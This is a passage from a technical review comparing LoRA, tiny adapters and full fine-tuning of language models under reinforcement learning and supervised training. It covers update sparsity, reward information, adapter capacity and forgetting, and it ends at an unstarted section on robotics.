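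In the second experiment, they froze different sets of weights in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B during RL. The scores are averages over four maths tests, and "small" means the weights closest to zero:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
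| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the principal half gave the lowest score at both lengths, as the theory predicts. It also moved the model's outputs away from the starting model more slowly than the other choices. Training the non-principal and small weights nearly matched full training after 500 steps, and this mask, unlike that of Mukherjee and colleagues, required no earlier RL run. The differences are modest, however, and two of the tests have only 30 problems each. Training only the small weights worked at least as well as training the non-principal half, though it involved slightly more weights, so a weight's size may matter as much as its relation to the principal directions.

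Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its adapter from the principal directions. It had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA in RL, and its training often collapsed earlier at higher learning rates. This fits their theory, but a higher learning rate can destabilise training for other reasons.

### A report that RL changed 98% of the weights

By contrast, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *How and Why LLMs Generalize* that RL changed 97.81% of the weights of Qwen3-14B, and that two versions of SFT changed 97.80% and 97.83%. They conclude from this that SFT and RL produce different behaviour because of their training objectives, not because of how many weights they change.

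For Qwen3-14B, the results of Zhu and colleagues imply that RL changed 31.7% of the weights and SFT changed 81.2%. Both papers use checkpoints from the same earlier study of maths training and appear to have measured the same RL model, so a difference in training stage is an unlikely explanation.

If both groups compared bfloat16 values, a stricter tolerance can't explain the gap either, because Zhu and colleagues' test already counts every difference between stored values. Comparing 32-bit files might give a figure near 98% for RL, given how many weights change in the master copy.

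But the number format wouldn't explain why the changes were almost equally large. Bai and colleagues report total changes of 29,134 for RL and 29,034 for SFT on reasoning traces, a difference of only 0.3%. That would be a strange coincidence, because their SFT settings allowed weights to move much further. By their description, the RL run had 140 steps with four minibatches each and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so a weight could typically move by at most about 0.0006. SFT had roughly 138 updates at 5 × 10⁻⁵, enough to move a weight by about 0.007.

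A mistake in the starting checkpoint would explain this better. If the comparison used a model much farther from the three trained models than they are from each other, such as a different release of Qwen3-14B, the three distances would be nearly equal. The shares of changed weights are also nearly identical within individual parts of the model, including 55.23% of the normalisation weights in all three cases. This explanation is only a guess, and repeating the comparison with the original files would settle it.

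The table also seems to contain a misprint. It lists 1.44 billion changed weights, about a tenth of a 14-billion-parameter model, whereas 14.4 billion would fit the percentage. For now, the lower figures seem more reliable. Bai and colleagues may still be right that the training objective matters most, but these weight counts are weak evidence for that.

### Small weight changes and large changes in behaviour

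Many tiny weight changes can have a large effect if they all push an output in the same direction. Suppose a layer's output is a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and the weights are around 0.02 with random signs. The output will typically be about 0.02 × √4096 = 1.28. If every weight changes by 0.0001, or 0.5% of its size, in the direction that raises the output for one input pattern, the output for that pattern rises by 4,096 × 0.0001 = 0.41, about a third of its typical size. If only 30% of the weights change, it still rises by about 0.12. These effects can add up across a model's dozens of layers.

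A different token early in an answer can also change everything that follows. For example, a small change in the probability that a model checks its work might lead to a different solution hundreds of tokens later.

A large change in the weights also need not change what the model computes, since the rotation experiment replaced the weights of whole matrices without affecting the computation. The size of the update does limit its immediate effect, because a layer's output changes by at most ‖ΔW‖ times the length of its input vector. Counting unchanged weights doesn't give such a limit, because the count ignores how far the other weights moved. Even the size of the update has predicted forgetting less well than KL divergence has.

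In nearly all the runs behind these figures, training could change every weight, and the visible changes were sparse because of the training signal, the learning rate and rounding. High update sparsity therefore does not show that the pretrained weights limited what the models could learn through RL.

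## How few parameters reinforcement learning needs

RL can raise a model's maths scores while training far fewer parameters than the model has. Training a few hundred has sometimes been nearly enough, and in one experiment training just 13 reportedly produced a large gain. The usual explanation is that a right-or-wrong reward carries very little information, so the model has little to store. This explanation only covers storage, though, and an adapter with plenty of capacity can still train badly.

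### One bit per answer

Thinking Machines expected small adapters to be enough for RL because of a simple count. When a model answers a maths problem and receives a reward of 1 or 0, the reward is the only new information, since the model wrote the answer itself. If the model succeeds with probability p, the reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.29 bits at p = 0.05 and to zero if the model always fails.

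In one experiment, the model answered about 10,000 problems 32 times each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give the adapter room for 6 million bits, almost 20 times what it needs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results. SFT can require much more storage, because language models typically have a loss of around 1 bit per token, so memorising a 500-token example answer could take 500 bits.

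The argument can be made more precise. For one answer y to a prompt x, the RL update is proportional to

A(x,y) ∇ log π(y|x).

The gradient term depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so information about which answers are correct enters only through the advantage A. If A can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the reward. This limit applies to methods that score each answer once, at the end. Feedback on every token could supply far more information.

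One bit per answer is an upper limit, and the real figure can be much lower. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 72% chance that all 32 of its answers will be wrong. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. This may explain a result in *Structure Over Scale*. Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained adapters on 5,399 very hard maths problems, and none of those that started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B reached 4%. They suspect that the model had too little pretraining, but a shortage of early rewards would have the same effect.

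Room for 6 million bits gives an adapter a vast number of possible settings, but it doesn't show that any of them solves maths problems, or that training will find one that does. A rank-1 adapter responds to only one direction in each matrix's input, however precisely its numbers are stored.

### Intrinsic dimension

The idea that fine-tuning needs few dimensions is older than the argument about rewards. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained models within a randomly chosen subspace:

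θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, z is a short vector of d trained numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads those numbers over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches a set share of full fine-tuning's performance, usually 90%. For RoBERTa, an early language model with a few hundred million weights, training 200 numbers was enough on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer trained numbers.

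This was supervised training, so tiny updates aren't unique to RL. But the task has only about 3,700 training pairs, each with a yes-or-no label, so its labels carry at most about 3,700 bits. In the amount of information it provides, the task is closer to RL with a right-or-wrong reward than to SFT on long worked solutions. That amount therefore seems to matter more than whether the training is supervised or RL.

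### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines tested the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data was known to improve its maths, which would make it harder to tell what the model had learned from RL. They tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter rank and for full fine-tuning. At the best rates, a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL.

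A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a bigger and generally harder set of problems, with answers limited to 8,192 tokens. Full fine-tuning and adapters of different ranks produced almost identical learning curves and similar results on held-out problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. With both methods, the models learned to reason at greater length, check their work and backtrack.

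Where the adapters were placed mattered as well as how many parameters they had. On MATH, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices, so a developer who considers only the number of parameters could put the adapters in the wrong place.

Hugging Face repeated the comparison for 500 steps on a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B. The average reward of a rank-1 adapter again followed that of full fine-tuning, but this was reward during training, not accuracy on a separate test.

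Rank 1 did much worse in Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (RLVR is RL with a reward that a program can check). They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 17,400 maths problems and tested it on six benchmarks:

| Trained | Reported average | Mean of the six listed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
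| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| All weights | 44.9 | 38.8 |

The last column is a plain mean of the benchmark scores listed in the paper, which doesn't match the averages the paper reports. The rank-1 adapter showed no gain by either measure. The rank-32 adapter also showed no gain by the plain mean, so the lack of improvement may not be specific to rank 1.

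The learning rate is one possible cause. Yin and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for both adapters and full fine-tuning and listed only lower alternatives, but Thinking Machines found that adapters need a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. However, Hugging Face's successful rank-1 run also used 10⁻⁵. The starting model had also been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which left little room for improvement, and full fine-tuning added only 2 to 4 points. The result is a reason not to assume that rank 1 always works, but only weak evidence that it lacks the capacity.

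### Training 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below rank 1. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a matrix W as follows:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V are frozen and hold the r strongest directions of W and their singular values. Each P is a fixed random r × r matrix. Training changes only the u numbers v₁ to v_u. The main experiments used r = 2, so the sum in brackets is a 2 × 2 matrix that recombines the two strongest directions of W.

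Several matrices can share the same parameter. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, so giving each matrix its own parameter would take 196. With 13 parameters, about 15 matrices share each one.

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. But they change far more than 13 weights, because every adapted matrix receives an update of rank up to 2. Reconstructing the trained model from those 26 bytes also requires the pretrained weights and the random matrices.

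TinyLoRA's updates also lie entirely within the strongest directions of each matrix. This fits poorly with Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' account, in which RL mostly avoids those directions. RL may avoid them when its updates are unrestricted, but it can evidently make progress within them. Yin and colleagues found that PiSSA ended with an accuracy of 0.2%, and this failure therefore probably needs some further explanation.

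These are the GSM8K results that Morris and colleagues give for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Trained numbers | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each size, so a badly chosen rate probably didn't cause the gap. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters. They argue that SFT has to learn everything in an example answer, including its wording, because nothing marks which parts matter. In RL, features of an answer unrelated to correctness tend to cancel out over many fresh samples. They add that SFT on the model's own answers might behave differently.

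The GSM8K run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem each time, so its rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. The 13 trained parameters, at 16 bits each, hold only 208 bits. If the 15-point gain is real, the model needed only a tiny fraction of the information in the rewards. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. That would explain this result, but it wouldn't settle whether RL can also add abilities.

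The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper's text reports that the untrained 7B model scores 76% on GSM8K, but its results table lists 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for the 3B model. If 88.2% is right, training 13 parameters improved the score by only 3.6 points, to the table's 91.8%, and the small SFT updates made the model worse. The two baselines could come from different prompts, or one could be a mistake.

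### Harder maths problems

For harder tests, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult problems and averaged the scores on six benchmarks, including GSM8K and the AIME:

| Model | Untrained | About 200 numbers | About 100,000 numbers | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

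Training 196 parameters improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 12.9 points, or 87% of the 14.9 points gained from full training. The maths model achieved only 29% of its full-training gain with the same number of parameters. That share rose to 70% with 392 parameters, was still 70% with 6,272, and reached 80% with 100,352. The paper's general claim that tiny updates recover 90% of the improvement therefore doesn't hold for the maths model.

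Some of the remaining gap could be due to chance. On the 2024 AIME, the maths model scored 30% with 100,352 trained parameters and 40% with full training, a difference of three problems out of 30. However, full training scored higher on five of the six benchmarks and tied on the other.

A lack of storage is a less obvious explanation. The rewards from three passes through the problems, with eight answers per problem, would supply at most about 205,000 bits. The adapter could hold about 201,000 bits at 2 bits per parameter, and many of the rewards must have carried less than one bit. The adapter should therefore have had enough room, so either its form excluded the best solutions or training failed to find them.

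The comparison with full training is also uncertain. Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully trained models from an earlier paper by Zeng and colleagues, *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They copied most of its settings, but small differences in training or testing could still matter when the gap is a few points. According to its title, the earlier paper also studied base models, while the TinyLoRA table labels two of them "Instruct". If the untrained scores belong to base models, some of the apparent gain came from instruction tuning before the adapter was trained, and the 87% figure is too high.

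Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and improved very little with fewer than five. With 100 trained parameters, the 3B Llama model scored 60% on GSM8K and the 3B Qwen model 74%. The number of parameters RL needs thus depends heavily on what the model learned beforehand, so 13 is not a general figure for learning to reason.

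### Room in the adapter, but no solution found

An adapter can sometimes hold a better solution than RL finds for it. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used RL to train a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3.5-4B, then used on-policy distillation to train a TinyLoRA version to imitate the resulting model. On maths, the imitator earned about 10% more reward than TinyLoRA trained directly with RL for the same number of steps, so a lack of capacity does not explain direct RL's lower reward. Feedback on every token from the rank-64 model evidently made good parameter values easier to find, though direct RL might have caught up with more steps.

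Tiny adapters trained to imitate larger ones reached 84% to 97% of the larger adapters' accuracy on maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Tiny updates can therefore work outside maths, at least when a larger adapter serves as the teacher.

Such small updates also limit how much a model can memorise. If an update compresses to C bits and there are m training problems, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is very likely to be at most about

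√(C ln 2 / 2m)

below accuracy on the training problems (the full bound has a few smaller terms). With the 456,285 maths problems in this study, a 5,000-bit update would give a margin of about 6 points. The rank-64 adapters took up nearly 15,000 times as much space on average, which would make the margin over 100 times larger and the guarantee worthless. For the tiny updates, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the base model, so the gains can't just be memorised training answers. The guarantee does assume that the base model hadn't already seen the problems in pretraining.

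Giving the adapter more room can even make the result worse. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B's base model with adapters of different ranks on their set of very hard problems:

| Rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% |
| 8 | 78.1% |
| 32 | 77.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% |
| 128 | 4.7% |
| 256 | 2.3% |

The paper calls this rank collapse. The rank-256 adapter could have represented the solution that the rank-1 adapter found, because any rank-1 update is also a possible rank-256 update with the other 255 directions contributing nothing. Training led it to a different solution, so the cause can't be a lack of capacity. Full fine-tuning, which has even more freedom, scored 77.3%.

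Thinking Machines saw no such collapse with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate for every rank, so tuning it for each rank might move the threshold or remove it. A shared rate isn't obviously a serious mistake, since the best rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512 in Thinking Machines' supervised runs, but RL may be more sensitive to the learning rate.

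The threshold also depended on the batch size. When Kazakov and Javat doubled the batch from 64 to 128 answers, the accuracy of the rank-64 adapter fell from 73.1% to 8.7%, and a run with another random seed gave almost the same result. They made only one pass through the data, so the larger batch also halved the number of updates. Having fewer updates seems unlikely to explain the collapse by itself, because the accuracy of a rank-8 adapter fell only to 64.0% under the same conditions.

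It is unclear why the rank-256 adapter failed. A conference abstract of *Structure Over Scale* attributes the failure to degenerate solutions that earn rewards without coherent reasoning. It also claims that adapters with more built-in structure consistently beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The full paper is more cautious. Over three seeds, full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% and the two structured adapters 74.4% and 75.1%, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 points, so none was clearly better. Kazakov and Javat also found that the failed rank-256 adapter's update was spread more widely over different directions than that of the working rank-64 adapter, so an update confined to too few directions can't be the whole explanation.

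Rank also affects how far the model's behaviour moves. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K with GRPO, a common RL method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. KL divergence from the starting model grew with rank, and was roughly ten times higher at ranks of 64 and above than at ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy hardly changed, and without a KL penalty the 3B Qwen model scored between 75.6% and 77.6% on GSM8K at every rank from 4 to 128.

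Rottman and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty made little difference to a rank-16 adapter on Google's Gemma-3-1B, but that the reward under full fine-tuning fell to zero. They conclude that low rank can itself keep training stable. However, their full fine-tuning run used the same learning rate as the adapters (5 × 10⁻⁶), which is about where Miahi and Belilovsky found that full RL training became unstable. A lower rate might have prevented the failure without freezing any weights. The runs also lasted only 300 steps and used one seed, so they can't show whether a low-rank adapter would stay close to the starting model over a much longer run.

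## Supervised fine-tuning with the pretrained weights frozen or free

SFT uses more of an adapter's capacity than RL does, because a worked answer can carry hundreds of bits of information, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one. Well-tuned adapters still usually match full fine-tuning on datasets of the size common in post-training. They fall behind when the data contain far more information than they can store, as in training on billions of tokens of new text. Freezing the pretrained weights has failed outright in robotics, where the model had to produce a new kind of output and all the trained weights were outside the frozen part.

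### Code and maths on Llama 2

The best-known evidence against adapters is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on code and maths, using two kinds of data for each. Instruction tuning used questions with answers, 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths, repeated up to 16 times. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw Python code or mathematical web pages. They put adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on every weight matrix, and tuned the learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

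These are the best scores, on GSM8K for maths and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for code:

| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Maths, instruction tuning | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 20.3% | 29.3% |

In instruction tuning, the largest adapter matched full fine-tuning. Smaller adapters did much worse on code, where rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7% after four passes through the data. On maths, rank 64 reached 62.4%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that maths problems in English are closer to Llama 2's pretraining data, so fine-tuning had to change the model less. On a broad mixture of chat and other tasks, even the lower ranks matched full fine-tuning.

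In continued pretraining, no adapter matched full fine-tuning. The rank-256 adapter needed all 20 billion tokens of code to reach the score that full fine-tuning had reached with 4 billion. The final gap on code is only about six problems out of 164, close to the test's sampling error. The gap on maths is much more reliable, since it is nine points on a test of 1,319 problems. Both gaps grew during training.

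The tie on code instruction tuning also depends on the sampling temperature. The scores above come from a low temperature, which makes the model favour its most probable tokens. At a higher temperature, full fine-tuning beat the rank-256 adapter when the models had fewer than 64 tries per problem, and the two were equal with 64 or more.

### What each method forgot

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After continued pretraining on code, the fully trained model scored 54.5% and the rank-256 adapter 61.7%. After instruction tuning on code, full fine-tuning scored 41.4% and a rank-64 adapter 50.9%. After training on maths, the scores hardly differed. Full training scored 61.3% and adapters 61.6% after continued pretraining, and 55.9% and 56.7% after 16 passes of instruction tuning.

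The "forgets less" in the paper's title therefore applies mostly to code. A method that learns less might also be expected to forget less, so the useful comparison is between models that learned equally well. In instruction tuning on code, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. Weight decay and attention dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, did not protect against forgetting in this way. On maths, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting, and in continued pretraining it gained its nine points with almost no extra forgetting.

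### The rank of a full update

To find out why adapters did worse, Biderman and colleagues took the models whose weights had all been trained in continued pretraining on code and subtracted the original weights. They then counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variance in the change to each weight matrix. After 0.25 billion tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, and it rose with further training. In one 4096 × 4096 attention matrix, it was roughly 2,000.

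They suggest this may explain the gap, but they also found that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix gives it a similar spectrum of singular values. Much of the update's high rank might therefore come from training noise, and the useful part might lie in far fewer directions. They accept that good low-rank solutions may exist even though full fine-tuning doesn't usually find them. They made the measurement only for continued pretraining on code, so it is weak evidence about instruction tuning, where the adapters did best.

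### A wider sweep of ranks and learning rates

In 2025, Thinking Machines repeated the comparison with newer Llama and Qwen models and ranks from 1 to 512. They trained for one pass on Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a set of long reasoning examples. They measured log loss (how little probability the model assigns to the correct text) instead of scoring sampled answers, because loss is much less noisy than scores on a 164-problem test. They tried a range of learning rates for every condition and plotted the lowest loss any rate had reached at each step.

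High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss curves, with loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Smaller adapters followed the same line for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, so running out of capacity makes training less efficient but doesn't set a fixed floor on the loss. With a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank adapters beat full fine-tuning on one dataset and lost to it on the other, which probably indicates how much these comparisons vary by chance.

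Thinking Machines roughly estimates that a parameter can store 2 bits and a token carries 1 bit of information, which suggests when an adapter should fall behind. A rank-256 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, so it can hold about 1.3 billion bits. The continued-pretraining data would need around 20 billion. In Biderman and colleagues' code runs, a clear ordering by rank appeared after the first billion tokens, about when even the largest adapter would have been filling up.

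The same arithmetic does not explain the weaker results on code instruction tuning. A rank-64 adapter can store about 320 million bits and the dataset had only 73 million tokens, yet the adapter scored 8 points below full fine-tuning. Either training used the adapter's capacity poorly, or the rank mattered for some reason other than capacity.

A test by Baseten (2025), an AI infrastructure company, fits the capacity account better. On a clinical note-writing task, rank-1 and rank-4 adapters began to lag behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while adapters of rank 8 and above kept up. With about 1,000 output tokens each, those examples hold roughly 30 million bits. For comparison, a rank-4 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could hold about 24 million bits and a rank-8 adapter about 48 million.

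Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, since one wrong token can make a program fail. But *How Much is Too Much?* (2025) compared accuracy on reasoning and recall tasks, and also reports that LoRA was competitive with full SFT and sometimes better, particularly on reasoning at certain ranks. Choosing the best of several ranks after seeing the results does give LoRA a slight advantage.

### Large batches

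Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that a higher rank did not fix this. The batch size is the number of examples that the model processes before each update. When they trained on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 with a batch of 32, the gap between the two methods was small and shrank during training, but with large batches it persisted.

The likely cause is that training two matrices whose product is the update differs from training the update itself. Full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent moves W directly against its gradient G. With an adapter, one step at learning rate η changes the product BA by approximately

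−η(α/r)(GAᵀA + BBᵀG),

which is a formula from He and colleagues in the notation used here. The gradient reaches the weights only after multiplication by AᵀA or BBᵀ, which depend on the adapter's current values. At the start B is zero, so the second term vanishes and A receives no useful training signal until B has grown. Even a full-rank adapter, which could represent any update, would therefore follow a different path from full fine-tuning.

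*Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* gives some support for this. In its RoBERTa experiments, LoRA's updates often failed to approach those of full fine-tuning even when the rank equalled the full dimension of the matrix, and the suggested reason is again difficulty in optimisation. The batch-size penalty won't matter much to many developers, because both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches. It matters more to those who want large batches to make full use of a cluster.

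### Adapters on attention alone

The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later studies did the same. Thinking Machines found that this hurts performance a lot in SFT, as it did in RL. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices (250 million parameters) did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices (240 million). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters didn't improve results further. Biderman and colleagues saw the same weakness on code, and found that most of the gain from adapting all the matrices came from the MLP ones.

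Attention adapters can store less, as later measurements confirm, but they also learned more slowly on small datasets, where storage shouldn't matter. Thinking Machines suggest this is because they leave out the MLPs, which contain most of the weights. Early in fine-tuning, the effect of one training example on another depends on the dot product of their gradients, and the layers with the most weights dominate that product. An adapter can therefore imitate full fine-tuning only if it covers those layers.

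### Tuning errors and real limits

Some of the poor results in earlier comparisons came from applying adapters only to attention layers, and others came from badly chosen learning rates. In more than 3,000 experiments on LoRA and 20 of its variants, He and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered more than any other setting. With good settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants designed to improve on it. It is unclear even which learning rate to try first, since one version of Thinking Machines Lab's documentation recommends 20 to 100 times the full fine-tuning rate, depending on model size, instead of about ten times.

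Researchers also disagree about the scale factor α. Biderman and colleagues found that a rank-256 adapter did much better with α = 512 than with 256 or 32, at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines used α = 32 at all ranks and couldn't improve on it. They point out that, under Adam, changing the learning rates and the initial size of A can exactly cancel a change in α. When Biderman and colleagues tried to make up for a low α with a higher learning rate, training became unstable, but they varied only the learning rate, so the two findings may be compatible.

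The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning remains in continued pretraining. Biderman and colleagues found it even though they adapted every matrix, searched over learning rates and set α to twice the rank. Thinking Machines agree that LoRA underperforms when the data exceed its capacity. So freezing the pretrained weights and training a small adapter limits learning from very large datasets. The limit comes from the adapter's size, and for post-training datasets a developer can usually avoid it by choosing a higher rank.

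### Equal scores from different weights

Two models with the same score may have changed in different ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) studied RoBERTa models they trained themselves and Biderman and colleagues' Llama models. They computed the singular vectors of each weight matrix, the directions in which it acts, before and after training. For each of the ten strongest directions in the trained matrix, they found the most similar direction in the pretrained one, using cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). If that similarity was below a chosen threshold, they called the trained direction an intruder dimension.

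The pretrained directions span the whole space, so an intruder has to be a combination of many of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would have a similarity of only about 0.06 to the closest pretrained direction.

LoRA introduced intruder dimensions in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even when anything below a cutoff of 0.6 to 0.9 counted as an intruder, and a rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths had none. A higher-rank update can spread over more directions, which may explain the difference. Suppose an update has a total size of 10, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. Its strength in each direction is about 0.22 if it is spread evenly over 2,000 directions, but 2.5 if it is spread evenly over 16. At 2.5, it is far more likely to be comparable in strength to the strongest directions the matrix already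 had.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest one in each matrix and changed its strength:

W' = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here ΔW is the whole fine-tuning update, σ is the intruder's singular value, and u and v are its singular vectors. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In a rank-256 adapter trained on maths, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting (measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text) by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening a pretrained direction of similar strength increased forgetting.

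That control makes the causal claim fairly convincing for LoRA. But intruders can't be the main cause of forgetting in general, because full fine-tuning had none and usually forgot more. They are more useful for explaining why some adapters forget much more than others. With a higher learning rate, or with α fixed at 8, adapters reached about the same accuracy on the new task but had more intruders and forgot more. In some RoBERTa runs with high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

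The order also reversed when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each adapter added its own intruder dimensions, and LoRA lost its earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. RoBERTa is a small, old model and the tasks were mostly simple classification, so the effect could be smaller in current models. The result is still a reason to keep a separate adapter for each task.

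### How many facts fit in an adapter

New facts should be the hardest thing for an adapter to learn, because the model can't work them out from what it already knows. Researchers can measure this learning by counting the facts a model learns. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on varying numbers of new facts. But facts differ in how easily the model could have guessed them, so such counts don't carry over well from one dataset to another.

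Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, avoided the problem by training on random tokens. A sequence of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and none of them are predictable. If the trained model assigns the sequence a probability p, it needs −log₂ p bits to encode it, and any saving below 704 must be memorised. Tan and colleagues added more sequences until the total stopped rising. On a model with 2.2 million weights, after 256,000 steps, they found:

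| Weights trained | Number | Bits stored per trained weight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLPs, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 2.53 bits per parameter after 64,000 steps, and the figure was still rising. The usual estimate of 2 bits is therefore reasonable but slightly low. MLP adapters stored about 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size on the small model, and over four times as much on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

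They also tested whether the adapter needs good pretrained weights beneath it. A rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a frozen model with random weights, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained model. But the random model's outputs were so small that it could never assign any token a probability above about 2%. Once Tan and colleagues trained one extra number to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one. The adapter's capacity to store arbitrary information evidently didn't come from pretraining. Frozen weights can still restrict an adapter, though, through something as simple as the size of the outputs.

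For a 7-billion-parameter model, a rank-16 adapter on all layers has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. A random eight-digit ID number contains 26.4 bits (log₂ of the 90 million possibilities), so the adapter has room for about 3 million of them, assuming the prompt identifies the person each number belongs to and the model wastes no space.

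Learning them is harder than this suggests. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues hid 36 such numbers among 2,000 training examples and made three passes through the data with a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The numbers contained about 950 bits in total, and the adapter had room for more than 4 million. SFT stored this much of each number:

| Appearances in the training data | Bits stored, of 26.4 |
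|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 23.8 |

Even in the last row, 2.6 bits are missing, so the model gives the correct number a probability of about one in six. The adapter has enough space to store the rest, so a developer whose adapter fails to learn new facts may need to try repeating them more often before raising the rank. Tan and colleagues didn't run this test with full fine-tuning, which might also need many repetitions. The model learned none of these numbers through RL because it never happened to write one.

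### Frozen models that have to move a robot

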